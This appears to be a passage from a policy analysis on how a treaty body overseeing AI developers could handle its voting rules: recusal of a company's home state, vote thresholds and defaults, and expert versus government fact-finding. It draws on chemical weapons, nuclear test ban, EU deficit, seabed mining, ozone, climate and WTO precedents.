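### What the state gives up

At a minimum, recusal means that the company's home state cannot vote. A treaty can also bar it from the debate, deny it access to evidence, or stop it from helping to choose the investigators.

The African Union has the strictest rule on participation in debate. In a closed meeting, a member that is party to the matter presents its case and then withdraws from the discussion and the decision. This lets the other members talk more freely, which is useful if they depend on the absent state for trade or security. But the state cannot correct mistakes made after it leaves, and an ally still in the room can tell it what was said.

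Whether a company's home state should have access to evidence depends mainly on timing. A government that learns about an inspection early can warn the company, which can then hide or delete evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the point of entry. During the inspection, the inspected state can protect confidential information unrelated to the treaty. Afterwards, it would be unfair to withhold the evidence from the state that has to answer it, and under the convention that state promptly receives the final report.

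The case for exclusion is strongest when the body chooses investigators, because biased fact-finding affects everything that follows. The OPCW's director-general selects the inspectors for a challenge inspection. The accusing state may only propose an observer, whom the inspected state can refuse, although the report must record the refusal. ICAO's rules for disputes provide for a committee of five Council representatives from states "not concerned in the disagreement". That seems broader than the voting rule, which excludes only the parties. The difference makes sense, since it's much easier to find five uninvolved members in a council of 36 than the 19 needed for a decision. (Members of expert panels need separate conflict-of-interest rules, because they do not represent governments.)

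For the developer's home states, the treaty could say:

> A home state may submit evidence, answer questions and reply to the investigators' report. It shall then withdraw, and it shall not vote or take part in choosing investigators.

A home state can get around a recusal rule by lobbying outside the meeting. The African Union's protocol allows the council to consult interested parties informally. A rule can't prevent governments from talking privately, but it can require the home state to put its factual claims in writing so that the other side can answer them.

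### Whether the threshold and quorum shrink

ICAO has not resolved the problem that arose in the MH17 case, where Australia's recusal worked like a vote against its own complaint. In practice the Council requires 19 votes, more than half of its 36 members, even when some of them cannot vote. Members can lose their votes for several reasons besides being a party to the dispute, including unpaid contributions.

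Several delegations in ICAO's working group wanted to count only the members entitled to vote, arguing that the convention's drafters could not have intended a deadlock. Others preferred the existing practice. The group passed the question to ICAO's Legal Committee without expressing a strong preference.

Under this rule, a government can block a decision by accusing enough Council members. Russia has brought a case against 37 states over the airspace restrictions and aviation sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine. If 18 of those states had seats on the Council when it voted, only 18 members could vote, and no outcome could get the required 19 votes. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal*, an article on the case, considers several changes to the voting procedure but recommends keeping the existing one.

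A quorum, the number of members who must be present, can cause the same trouble. The African Union's council has a quorum of two-thirds of its total membership, or 10 of 15. If one member withdraws as an interested party and does not count as present, five of its allies can block a decision by staying away.

A fixed vote threshold does not always help the accused state, however. In the chemical weapons system, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 Council members vote to stop it. If the accusing and inspected states both sit on the Council, their recusal makes the inspection harder to stop, because the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members, or nearly 80% of them.

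For ordinary decisions, the threshold should shrink, but with a lower limit:

> Members that must step aside do not count toward the quorum or the total used to calculate the majority. A decision also needs the votes of more than half of the council's full membership. If too few members can vote, the full conference shall decide.

In the council of 25, excluding two home states leaves 23 members, and a two-thirds majority is 16 votes. Excluding ten leaves 15 members, and two-thirds would be only ten votes, so the minimum of 13 applies. If 13 or more members had to step aside, the case would go to the conference. Accusers could try to force a referral by naming many home states, which is another reason to settle the register in advance.

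### Vermeule's case against recusal

Even a carefully written recusal rule may be a mistake. Vermeule calls the principle that no one should judge their own case a "misleading half-truth". He writes about American public law, where legislators set their own pay and judges hear lawsuits about judges' salaries. In his view, impartiality is one benefit among several, and an argument for recusal has to show that excluding the interested person would make the decision better overall.

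Sometimes nobody impartial is available to decide. In 1816, opponents of the US Supreme Court objected that federal judges who reviewed state courts were ruling on the extent of their own power. Justice Joseph Story answered that somebody had to have the final word. If state courts had it, they would be ruling on their own power instead. International councils have a similar problem, because the home state's allies may depend on it for trade or defence, while its rivals gain if its companies have to stop work. Excluding only the home state removes a vote biased towards the company and can let countries biased against it decide the outcome. A wide recusal rule makes this worse. If all four countries linked to the developer had to step aside, a country with a competing developer could still vote.

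Recusal can also remove the people who know the most about a decision. Those with a stake in it have the most reason to learn about it, and a home state's regulators may have supervised the company for years. American judges can usually stay on a case after the evidence has given them a low opinion of the defendant, because removing them would also remove what they have learned about the case.

Vermeule makes the related point that people work harder on decisions that affect them. A home state is more likely to find a flaw in the evidence against its company than a government with a small delegation and nothing at stake.

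Recusals may also leave too few people to decide. American courts deal with this through the *rule of necessity*. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer 2007) sums it up with a court's phrase, "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". Vermeule is not persuaded, and suggests that if nobody impartial can hear a case, perhaps it should not go ahead. That would be a poor answer for an oversight body, because without a decision the company carries on. Referring the case to a larger conference seems better than either option, if the conference can meet soon enough.

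His last concern is independence. When the drafters of the US Constitution discussed who should pay members of Congress, some objected to letting legislators set their own salaries. But Alexander Hamilton warned against having the states pay them, because "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." The drafters let Congress set its own pay, accepting the risk of self-dealing to avoid dependence on the states. Likewise, whoever can disqualify a council member has some control over the council's decisions, so moving that power to an outside body could weaken the council.

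Vermeule suggests looking for other safeguards. In 1787 James Madison feared that a majority in Congress would expel its opponents. He left the decision with Congress but persuaded the other drafters to require a two-thirds vote. Gouverneur Morris objected that a few members could then protect someone who deserved expulsion. Both worries apply to the developer, because its home state may face a narrow group of rivals but may also have allies willing to protect the company.

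### When a right to be heard is enough

Take Care's *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* (2017), a short reply to another of Vermeule's arguments, was written after President Trump dismissed the director of the FBI. It argues for recusal because people who judge their own case may make mistakes, face a temptation to act corruptly, and find it hard to convince others that the process was honest. It argues that these problems remain even when the people judging are innocent and sincere, and that they apply to stopping an investigation as much as to deciding a verdict.

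Convincing others is especially important for an oversight body, which relies on governments to accept and carry out its decisions. If the home state casts the deciding vote to clear its own company, other governments have little reason to believe the finding, even if it is correct. Daly's *Administrative Law Values III* quotes a legal definition of independence as a framework that secures impartiality partly "in the perception of the public". But the home state also has to trust the process, and it may not if a rival keeps its vote.

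Vermeule's own approach allows a narrow recusal rule. He asks whether the benefits of one more safeguard outweigh its drawbacks, and the drawbacks of removing one vote in 25 are usually small. He also mentions that members of Congress, by custom, do not vote on their own expulsion. Congress decides expulsions itself, by a two-thirds vote that excludes the member concerned, and a council could treat a home state in much the same way.

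Giving the home state a right to be heard but not to vote almost completely answers the objections about expertise and effort. The home state can still supply its files, challenge weak evidence and explain what a closure would cost. The arrangement works best when the decision concerns a single company with only one or two home states, and enough of the remaining members have no close connection to either side.

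Letting the home state speak does much less to protect it from hostile rivals, because they can listen and then vote against it anyway. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly deals with this by excluding both the accusing and the accused state when the Council votes on stopping an inspection. A rival can get around that by asking a friendly government to make the accusation, so a treaty could also exclude any state that is home to the company's main competitor. To balance bias, the International Court of Justice instead lets a judge hear a case involving the judge's own country and allows the opposing state to appoint a judge if the court has none of its nationality.

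On a council with a two-thirds rule, letting both governments vote would still favour the home state, because it takes two yes votes to offset one no vote. Excluding both is therefore better if the aim is to remove that advantage. Each side's allies can still vote, however, and a home state with few allies may reasonably want a two-thirds threshold before it agrees to give up its vote.

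## What happens when the vote fails to reach the threshold

A two-thirds threshold protects a home state only if the body takes no action when a vote falls short. Under a reverse decision rule, action goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to block it, so the threshold protects the accusers instead.

In the council of 25, the accusers had 13 of the 20 votes cast, one short of the 14 they needed under a two-thirds rule, so the measure failed. If the company's defenders instead needed two-thirds to stop the measure, their seven votes would not be enough, and it would go ahead.

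The default decides every case in which neither side reaches the threshold. If the threshold is a share *q* of the votes cast, this happens whenever support lies between 1 − *q* and *q*. That range includes only ties under a simple majority, but it runs from one-third to two-thirds under a two-thirds rule and from 25% to 75% under a three-quarters rule. The default therefore matters more as the threshold rises. If the threshold is a share of all members instead of votes cast, abstentions help whichever side the default favours. Under a reverse decision rule, members who abstain out of caution therefore help the accusers instead of protecting the home state.

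Votes can routinely fall short of the threshold. The European Commission reported in 2017 that EU governments had never reached a qualified majority for or against authorising a genetically modified food or feed. Each time, an appeal committee voted again and also failed to reach one. The decision then went to the Commission, which usually authorised the product.

### Trade rulings before and after 1995

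Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, a small panel heard each dispute between governments and wrote a report. The report had no legal force until the members adopted it by consensus, so any member, including the losing government, could block it. In 1988 the European Economic Community admitted that this might seem "illogical", according to *Arrested Norm Development*. Losing governments often let reports through anyway, probably because they expected to win other cases, but they blocked some important ones. Panels ruled against European restrictions on banana imports in 1993 and 1994, and neither report was adopted.

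Article 2.4 of the WTO's dispute settlement text still requires the Dispute Settlement Body, where all members sit, to decide by consensus. Under Article 16.4, however, that body adopts a panel report within 60 days unless a party appeals or the members agree by consensus *not* to adopt it. Article 17.14 applies the same rule to appeal rulings, with a 30-day limit. To stop a ruling, the loser now needs the agreement of every member present, including the winner. Members have never rejected a ruling this way.

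Recusal would weaken this rule. If both parties had to step aside, the winner could no longer object to a rejection and would need a third government to object instead.

The banana dispute shows how much difference the new default made. The United States and four Latin American countries brought the complaint again under the WTO and won. The Dispute Settlement Body adopted the rulings in September 1997, and the Europeans could not block them. But they did not fully comply, and in 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against $191.4 million of European trade a year. The Europeans settled with the Latin American exporters only in December 2009. The reverse rule gave the rulings legal force and allowed retaliation, but the Europeans still decided when to change their import rules.

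The World Trade Organization's Dispute Settlement Body appoints appeal judges by ordinary consensus, so a single government can keep a seat empty. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each case. Members serve four-year terms under Article 17.2 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding. The United States began blocking all appointments in 2017. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell to one member, too few to hear new cases.

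A panel report cannot be adopted until any appeal ends, so a losing government can now regain something very close to its old veto by appealing to a court that cannot hear cases. Indonesia did so in December 2022, after losing a case that the European Union had brought against its ban on exporting nickel ore, which Indonesia wanted for its own smelters.

In February 2020 the USTR, the American trade office, complained that the judges ignored a 90-day limit on appeals, which they had generally met before 2011. It also accused them of restricting America's ability to protect its workers and businesses. Some other members shared parts of this criticism, while the judges' defenders blamed the delays on complicated cases and scarce resources.

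Even if the complaints were fair, the reverse rule had left the United States with few ways to press them other than blocking appointments, because it could not stop a ruling it thought wrong. Drafters who reverse the default for rulings should expect governments to withhold consent where it is still required, such as for appointments or the budget. One safeguard would be to keep judges in office until the members agree on successors.

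### The inspection that no government has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members vote to stop it. If the accusing and accused states both have seats and step aside, nine of the other 39 members can ensure that it goes ahead by abstaining or staying away. Under the Council's usual two-thirds rule, the inspection would need 28 votes in favour.

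The timetable also favours the accuser. Opponents have only 12 hours to block an inspection, and the Council's deliberations "shall not delay the inspection process", under paragraph 16 of Article IX as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

Yet no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, even though some have suspected violations. In October 2021, 45 members questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. They used paragraph 2 of Article IX, which gives a government ten days to answer another's request for clarification. Russia answered with questions of its own, and none of the 45 then requested an inspection.

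A government thinking about requesting an inspection has to consider that the inspectors may find nothing. The inspected state can keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. That is long enough to move a small quantity of a chemical, and a clean report would then help a guilty government. The accuser must also supply the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal an intelligence source. Afterwards the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

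Fear of retaliation probably matters as well. The rule that protects a government's request for an inspection also protects requests made against it. A country with a large chemical industry or secret defence laboratories cannot count on 31 votes to stop an inspection of its own sites.

Nearly three decades without a request for an emergency inspection suggest that winning the vote was never the main obstacle, though the threat of inspection may have deterred some violations without anyone knowing. Some government has to make the accusation and accept the political consequences, and the reverse rule doesn't change that. The OPCW's other inspections mostly need no accusation, and its inspectors carried out more than 5,000 of them in 86 countries in the organisation's first 17 years, many at declared weapons sites. An oversight body that expects to use its emergency inspections should let its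 own staff propose them.

### Thirty votes for a nuclear inspection

The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty chose the opposite default in 1996. FAS's *Article IV*, an American paragraph-by-paragraph analysis of the treaty's verification rules, explains that an inspection needs at least 30 votes in the 51-member council within 96 hours, and that preparations stop if it does not get them.

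The negotiators called the alternatives "red light" and "green light". Under a red-light rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. According to ACRONYM Reports' *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the United States and most Western governments preferred this because some evidence of an explosion fades quickly. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel were among those that wanted a green-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead only if two-thirds or three-quarters of the council vote for it. They worried about harassment and about inspectors spying on military sites.

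The chairman, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, proposed that approval require a simple majority of 26 votes. China refused. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three-fifths, or 31 votes. In August 1996 China told the United States that it could not sign unless the threshold was higher than 26, and the Americans agreed to 30. The final rule reflects the need for China's signature more than any judgment about which kind of mistake would be worse.

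| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| If the council reaches no decision | Inspection goes ahead | Inspection does not start |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop it | 30 to start it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Accusing and accused states | Take no part in the decision | May speak but not vote |
| Support needed if both have seats | 9 of 39 not voting to stop it | 30 of 49 voting for it |

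The number of votes needed stays the same when some members cannot vote, as at ICAO, so recusal disadvantages only the accuser. If the accusing and accused states both sit on the council, the required share of the members who can vote rises from 59% to 61%.

An inspection is hard to begin, but once under way it continues by default. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation that is to run the inspections, the inspectors report within 25 days and then carry on unless 26 council members vote to end the inspection. They need 26 votes in favour to drill for samples or stay longer than 60 days. If they recommend ending the inspection themselves, it ends unless two-thirds of the council, or 34 members, vote to continue.

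Australia had suggested setting the default according to the quality of the evidence. Under its draft, a request based on the treaty's own monitoring stations would go ahead unless two-thirds of the council objected, while a request based only on a government's intelligence would need two-thirds in favour. This would have answered much of the concern about harassment without slowing the best-supported requests, and it seems better than the compromise that replaced it. An oversight body for companies could make a similar distinction between an alarm raised by its own inspectors and an allegation from a competitor's home state.

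Nobody has yet used the 30-vote rule or the rules that follow it. The treaty has not entered into force, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

### Fines for budget deficits

The European Union has tried both defaults in enforcing its limit on budget deficits. Members are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Under the old Article 104 of the EC Treaty, the finance ministers needed two-thirds of the weighted votes, excluding those of the state concerned, to take the main steps against a government that broke the limit. In autumn 2003, the European Commission recommended that the ministers find that France and Germany had done too little and give them formal notice to cut their deficits, the last stage before sanctions. The ministers voted on 25 November and did not reach the required majority, according to the Court of Justice of the European Communities'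 judgment in *Commission v Council* (2004).

A US diplomatic cable published by the news site Scoop lists eight governments that supported the Commission: Denmark, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Austria, the Netherlands, Finland and Greece. Under the vote weights of the time, they had 37 of the 77 votes on the finding and needed 52. Only eurozone members could vote on the formal notice, so Denmark and Sweden could not. The other six had 30 of the 60 votes and needed 40.

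France and Germany could vote in each other's cases, much as Poland and Hungary later could under Article 7. The Commission's recommendations would still have failed if both countries had been excluded, because the votes in favour would have been 37 of 67 and 30 of 50, both less than two-thirds.

A few hours later, the ministers adopted their own conclusions, which put the procedures on hold in return for promises from the two governments. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that only the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Spain voted against. That left 40 of 60 votes in favour in each case, exactly the two-thirds required. Each government voted in favour of the other, and without those ten votes the supporters would have had 30 of 50 and failed.

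The Commission took the ministers to court. According to the press release *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), the judges annulled the conclusions, partly because the ministers had changed their earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission. But the judges could not annul the failed votes, because a missed majority is not a decision, even an implied one. When the default is inaction, this gives a home state a considerable advantage, because its allies can protect it without giving reasons that a court might later examine.

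After the eurozone debt crisis, the European Union reversed the default for the last step, imposing a fine. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), the ministers first decide by an ordinary vote that a eurozone government has failed to correct its deficit. The Commission then has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2% of GDP. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within 10 days.

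A reverse rule would have changed the result in 2003. Even if every government outside the group of eight had voted against the Commission, they would have had only 40 of 77 votes on the finding and 30 of 60 on the notice. Neither is close to the two-thirds needed to reject a recommendation, so both recommendations would have stood.

The new rule had its first real test in July 2016, when the ministers found that Portugal and Spain had not taken effective action. Gros (2016) pointed out in *The second death of the Stability Pact* that any fine the Commission proposed would have been final unless a large majority of the ministers voted against it. On 27 July, a month after Britain voted to leave the Union, the Commission proposed cancelling both fines. The economics commissioner, Pierre Moscovici, explained that even symbolic sanctions "would not have been understood by the public", DW reported.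 On 8 August the ministers decided not to reverse the cancellation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure*.

No country had paid a deficit fine by 2016 (auf dem Brinke, *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine*, 2016), and none appears to have paid one since. A reverse rule gives power to whoever makes the proposal, including the power to be lenient. This one had moved the real decision from the ministers to the Commission, which proved no more willing to punish a government. Ministers who wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to amend the Commission's proposal.

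The same regulation did lead to fines for a different offence, misreporting deficit and debt figures. Article 8 uses the ordinary default for this offence, so the ministers must decide to impose a fine. The Commission opened an investigation into Spanish statistics in July 2014, according to Parltrack, and a year later the ministers fined Spain €18.93 million over false figures from the region of Valencia. They fined Austria in 2018 over figures from Salzburg.

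These cases were easier because the facts lay in the past, regional officials were mostly to blame, and the sums were small. By contrast, a deficit fine of 0.2% of GDP would have cost Spain about €2 billion. The size of a penalty probably affects willingness to impose it at least as much as the default outcome of a failed vote does.

### Mining plans that survive 34 votes against

The International Seabed Authority also uses a reverse default, but it favors the mining company, unlike those in the chemical and budget rules, which work against the state under suspicion. Under the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), the Legal and Technical Commission, the Authority's expert body, reviews an application first. If the commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of those voting disapprove, including a majority in each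 of its chambers. If the Council does not decide, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days.

The Council has 36 members, and three of its four chambers have four seats each. One chamber is for large consumers or importers of the minerals, one for major investors in seabed mining and one for countries that export the same minerals from mines on land. Two votes in any of these chambers are enough to prevent the Council from rejecting a plan, while blocking an ordinary decision takes three. If all 36 members vote, 34 could vote against a plan and still fail to reject it.

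The investors' chamber draws its members from the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining, directly or through their nationals. A company's sponsoring state may well be a member, and the rule does not require it to recuse itself. It would need the support of one other member to keep the vote from reaching the threshold.

The drafters chose this rule because industrialised countries had stayed out of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, partly over its mining rules. A company could spend years and a great deal of money on a site and then lose it to a hostile vote. The 1994 agreement removed most of that risk. It also refers disputes over a refusal to the convention's dispute settlement system, but has no matching provision for members that object to an approval.

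The agreement applies the same default to exploration and mining plans, but the default is easier to defend for exploration. A company that the Council wrongly refuses can apply again. Mining, however, removes metal-bearing nodules that take millions of years to form, and the tracks of mining tests from the 1970s are still visible on the ocean floor.

A second default in the agreement puts pressure on the Council to write its mining regulations. If a state requests them on behalf of a company that intends to apply, the Council has two years to adopt them. If it misses the deadline while an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan. Nauru made such a request in June 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023 without any regulations. Governments disagree about whether "consider" allows the Council to reject a plan. A default meant to speed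 up rule-making could therefore lead to mining without finished rules, and members that want to mine soon have less reason to compromise on the text.

### Which error is worse, and which can be undone?

When a vote misses the threshold, the body must either act or do nothing by default, and either may be a mistake. Drafters should choose the default by comparing the expected harm of the two mistakes. Suppose doing nothing about a real breach causes harm *L*, acting on a false allegation causes harm *M*, and the probability that the allegation is true is *p*. Acting is the better default if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *M*/(*L* + *M*). If missing a breach is nine times as bad as a needless inspection, the body should inspect whenever the chance of a breach is above 10%, compared with 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad.

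Nobody can measure these harms exactly, and the home state and its accusers will estimate them differently. They can often agree more easily on whether a mistake is reversible. If the body can correct an error next month, the harm lasts a month, whereas lost evidence cannot be recovered.

For the AI developer and its data centre, the comparison might look like this:

| Decision | If the body wrongly acts | If the body wrongly does nothing | Suggested default |
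|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the data centre | Some disruption and a risk to trade secrets | Evidence may disappear | Goes ahead |
| Halt work for a short period | Lost revenue and time | Possible harm that nobody can reverse | Goes ahead, then expires |
| Find that the company broke the rules | Lasting damage to its reputation | The body can vote again with better evidence | No finding |
| Penalise the home state | A resentful member, which may leave | The body can vote again later | No penalty |
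| License a new and risky activity | Possible harm that nobody can reverse | The company waits and reapplies | No licence |

The temporary halt is the most debatable entry. A few weeks may be enough for a competitor to overtake the developer, and restarting the work later would not give it back its lead. If the suspected danger is minor, an ordinary default would be better. A treaty could reserve the reverse rule for allegations of serious harm and, following the Australian idea, for requests from the body's own inspectors:

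> If the inspectors report a risk of serious harm, an order to suspend the work takes effect unless two-thirds of the members entitled to vote reject it within 72 hours. The order expires 30 days after the work stops unless a majority of those members renews it.

Under this rule, the company's defenders must quickly find the votes to prevent a halt, and its accusers must then find a majority to prolong it. That may also make the rule more acceptable to home states, which could otherwise refuse to join, as China threatened to do over nuclear inspections. The 30 days should run from the day the work stops. If they ran from the date of the order, the home state could let most of them pass before enforcing it.

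## Whether experts or government delegates make the finding

A recusal rule removes the home state from the vote but leaves its allies and rivals on the council. Drafters can keep all of these governments from deciding the facts by giving that decision to experts. In the case of the AI developer, a small expert panel would decide whether the company broke the rules, and the council of 25 would decide only what to do about it.

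Having experts make the finding would make it easier to see when a council was protecting a company, though it would not prevent that protection. In the *Palmer* case, experts could have compared the photographs with the tracking data and published their conclusion. They might have cleared the ship. If they had not, Russia could still have blocked the listing, but everyone would have known that it was doing so despite the experts' conclusion.

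### Russia's case before the ozone committee

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, sends suspected breaches to an Implementation Committee of ten member states. Its members are government delegates, not independent experts, and it can only make recommendations. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, a state "involved in a matter" takes no part in drawing up or adopting recommendations on it. That wording seems to cover the accuser as well as the accused, though the accused state can still join the discussion. The Meeting of the Parties, which includes all members, then makes the decision, and the procedure has no recusal rule for that stage.

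In May 1995 Russia announced that it could not stop making and using several of the chemicals by the 1 January 1996 deadline, and blamed the collapse of the Soviet Union. According to *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996), the committee treated the announcement as a report by Russia on itself, so no other government had to accuse it. Russia accepted most of the committee's draft decision but not the two paragraphs on monitoring and trade.

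Nobody disputed the facts, so the argument was about the response. Several of the governments taking part had interests of their own, but the recusal rule kept each government out of only its own case. Some developing countries that competed with Russia to export the chemicals wanted a wider ban on Russian exports. Bulgaria, which had warned that it might miss the same deadline, already had a seat on the committee. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995) records that the parties also gave a seat to Ukraine, which they expected to be in breach within weeks.

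At that meeting, in December 1995, Russia objected to the decision and demanded a vote but did not get one. The secretariat explained that when only one party objected, the practice was to adopt the decision by consensus and record the objection. Werksman calls this "consensus minus one" and found only one earlier example, a 1994 decision about which Japan had legal reservations. The meeting treated Russia's objection much as the League Council had treated Turkey's vote on Mosul. It could do so because Russia was alone, since Belarus and Ukraine, its most likely allies, had already accepted similar terms.

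The decision let Russia keep exporting to some former Soviet states, which implied that it could not export elsewhere. It also recommended international aid, with payments to depend on Russia settling any problems with the committee, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*. Russia protested but began to restrict its exports, probably in large part because of the money. The Global Environment Facility, which was paying to convert Russian factories, asked for the committee's opinion before it approved more funds. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* reported that ten donor countries later promised another $19 million to help close the factories that made the chemicals. An AI oversight body would have much less financial influence over a rich home state.

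The parties first formally suspended a member's rights in November 2025, when they stopped trade with North Korea in HCFCs, a group of refrigerant chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). North Korea called the suspension unacceptable and said that its cuts had depended on technical help it never received. Werksman had thought that the 1995 limits on Russia must also rest on the power to suspend rights, but the committee does not count them as a suspension.

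In both cases the evidence came from the accused state. Russia announced its own breach, and North Korea reported figures above its limits for 2021, 2023 and 2024. A developer that has secretly broken a rule is unlikely to report it, so a committee of this kind would also need inspectors.

### Individuals in place of states

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, an enforcement branch made these findings instead of government delegates. Its ten members had legal experience and served as individuals. Under the UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), a report from an expert review team could start a case, so the branch did not have to wait for one government to accuse another. The accused state could send representatives to argue its case, but they had to leave before the branch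 worked out its decision.

If the members could not reach consensus, a decision needed three-quarters of those present and voting, as well as a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of those from developing countries. The rules for filling the seats usually produced four members from industrialised countries and six from developing countries.

When all ten members voted, a three-quarters majority required eight votes, so any three members could block a finding. Under the double majority, two of the four members from industrialised countries could also block one, because the remaining two were not a majority of that group. Members from developing countries still needed three votes to block. The double majority therefore favoured the countries under review, since the branch could find only industrialised countries in breach. Climate Action Network (2021), a coalition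 of campaign groups, describes it as a safeguard against decisions that those countries might consider unfair or politically motivated.

The same device could fail badly for AI. If the United States and China were the only members of a group of leading home states, with one expert each, a majority would require both experts, so either expert could block every finding.

Members who serve as individuals can still be biased, so the branch also needed a rule on personal recusal. Under the UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022), members swear to disclose any interest that may conflict with their duties and to stay out of the matter. A government can also submit evidence of a conflict. If the member refuses to step aside, the full committee of 20 hears the member and decides. Half of the committee belongs to a separate advisory branch, so the decision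 is not left only to the member's colleagues on the case. The rule does not mention nationality, and a citizen of the accused state can apparently take part unless someone shows a conflict.

The branch's findings took effect without a vote of the member states. A country found to have missed its emission target could appeal to the member states, but only on the ground that the process had been unfair, and they could overturn the decision only by a three-quarters majority. But the consequences were not legally binding, because the member states never adopted the treaty amendment needed to make them so. In 2008 the branch suspended Greece from emissions trading because of problems with its system for counting emissions. It dropped a case about Canada the same year.

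The procedure's ordinary steps, from the first examination to the final decision, could take about 35 weeks if a country used all the time it was allowed. A developer could finish training a model and release it in that time. An expert panel would therefore work best with a temporary halt that takes effect before the panel finishes.

The World Trade Organization excludes panellists by nationality. Under Article 8 of its Dispute Settlement Understanding, a panel normally has three members, who serve as individuals. Panellists may not be citizens of the disputing countries, or of countries whose governments have joined the case as third parties because they have a substantial interest in it, unless the parties to the dispute agree otherwise. When the European Union is a party, the rule covers citizens of all its member states.

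Nationality is a crude test of bias, but it is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to question a panellist's honesty. The WTO did not use this test for its appeal judges, who could hear cases involving their own countries.

| | Montreal committee | Kyoto enforcement branch | WTO panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | Ten states | Ten individuals | Usually three individuals |
| Who chooses them | The member states | The member states | The disputing governments, or the director-general if they cannot agree |
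| Who must stay out | States involved in the case | Members with a conflict of interest | Citizens of the disputing countries and third parties, unless the disputing parties agree otherwise |
| What happens to the finding | The member states decide whether to accept it | It takes effect, with a limited right of appeal | It takes effect unless a party appeals or the members reject it by consensus |

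### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created an expert body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025, though the panel does not judge companies. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The founding resolution excludes UN staff and allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, including employer. Members must also disclose conflicts of interest. They come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), so only three countries can have two members.

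The UN General Assembly appointed the members of the artificial intelligence panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Under a consensus rule, the American objection could have stopped the appointments.

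Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said helped to manage a leading state-owned bank and had close links to other Russian institutions. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose that nominee without opposing the other 39. A limit on nationality does not address such ties, and a disclosure rule helps only if somebody can decide that a disclosed interest is disqualifying.

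The resolution on the UN's AI panel did not settle how the panel would get its rules of procedure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its author, Tony Oweke, had represented developing countries in the negotiations. Those countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, a plenary of member states decides on procedures, including conflict-of-interest policies. That gives the experts clearer rules but governments more control over them.

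The conclusions of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are not binding. The panel reviews existing research and has no power to inspect developers or decide whether they have broken a rule. In its first publication, a preliminary report released on 1 July 2026, it warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, the panel will also produce briefs on fast-moving issues, and its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

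Maria Ressa, one of the panel's two chairs, said that it included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This is a sensible standard for a report that governments will use as a common starting point, but it would be a poor one for an investigation of a company, because a few experts with doubts could block a finding just as a few friendly governments could. The panel warns that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it.

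### Who chooses the experts

Governments that cannot vote on a finding can still try to influence who makes it. In November 2025, the Montreal Protocol's parties failed to complete the election of the Implementation Committee because they could not agree on a nominee from Eastern Europe. The committee could not meet without its full membership, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026). The parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following July, where they elected Azerbaijan after Uzbekistan withdrew. Nothing suggests that anyone was trying to stop a particular case, but a government that wanted to could refuse to agree on a nominee.

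Since 2022, the Kyoto rules have kept members in office until the parties elect their successors, so blocking an election no longer empties a seat. At the WTO, if the disputing governments have not agreed on a panel's members within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to appoint them. Neither rule removes the pressure on an expert who wants another term and needs a government's support to get it. A single long term would reduce that pressure.

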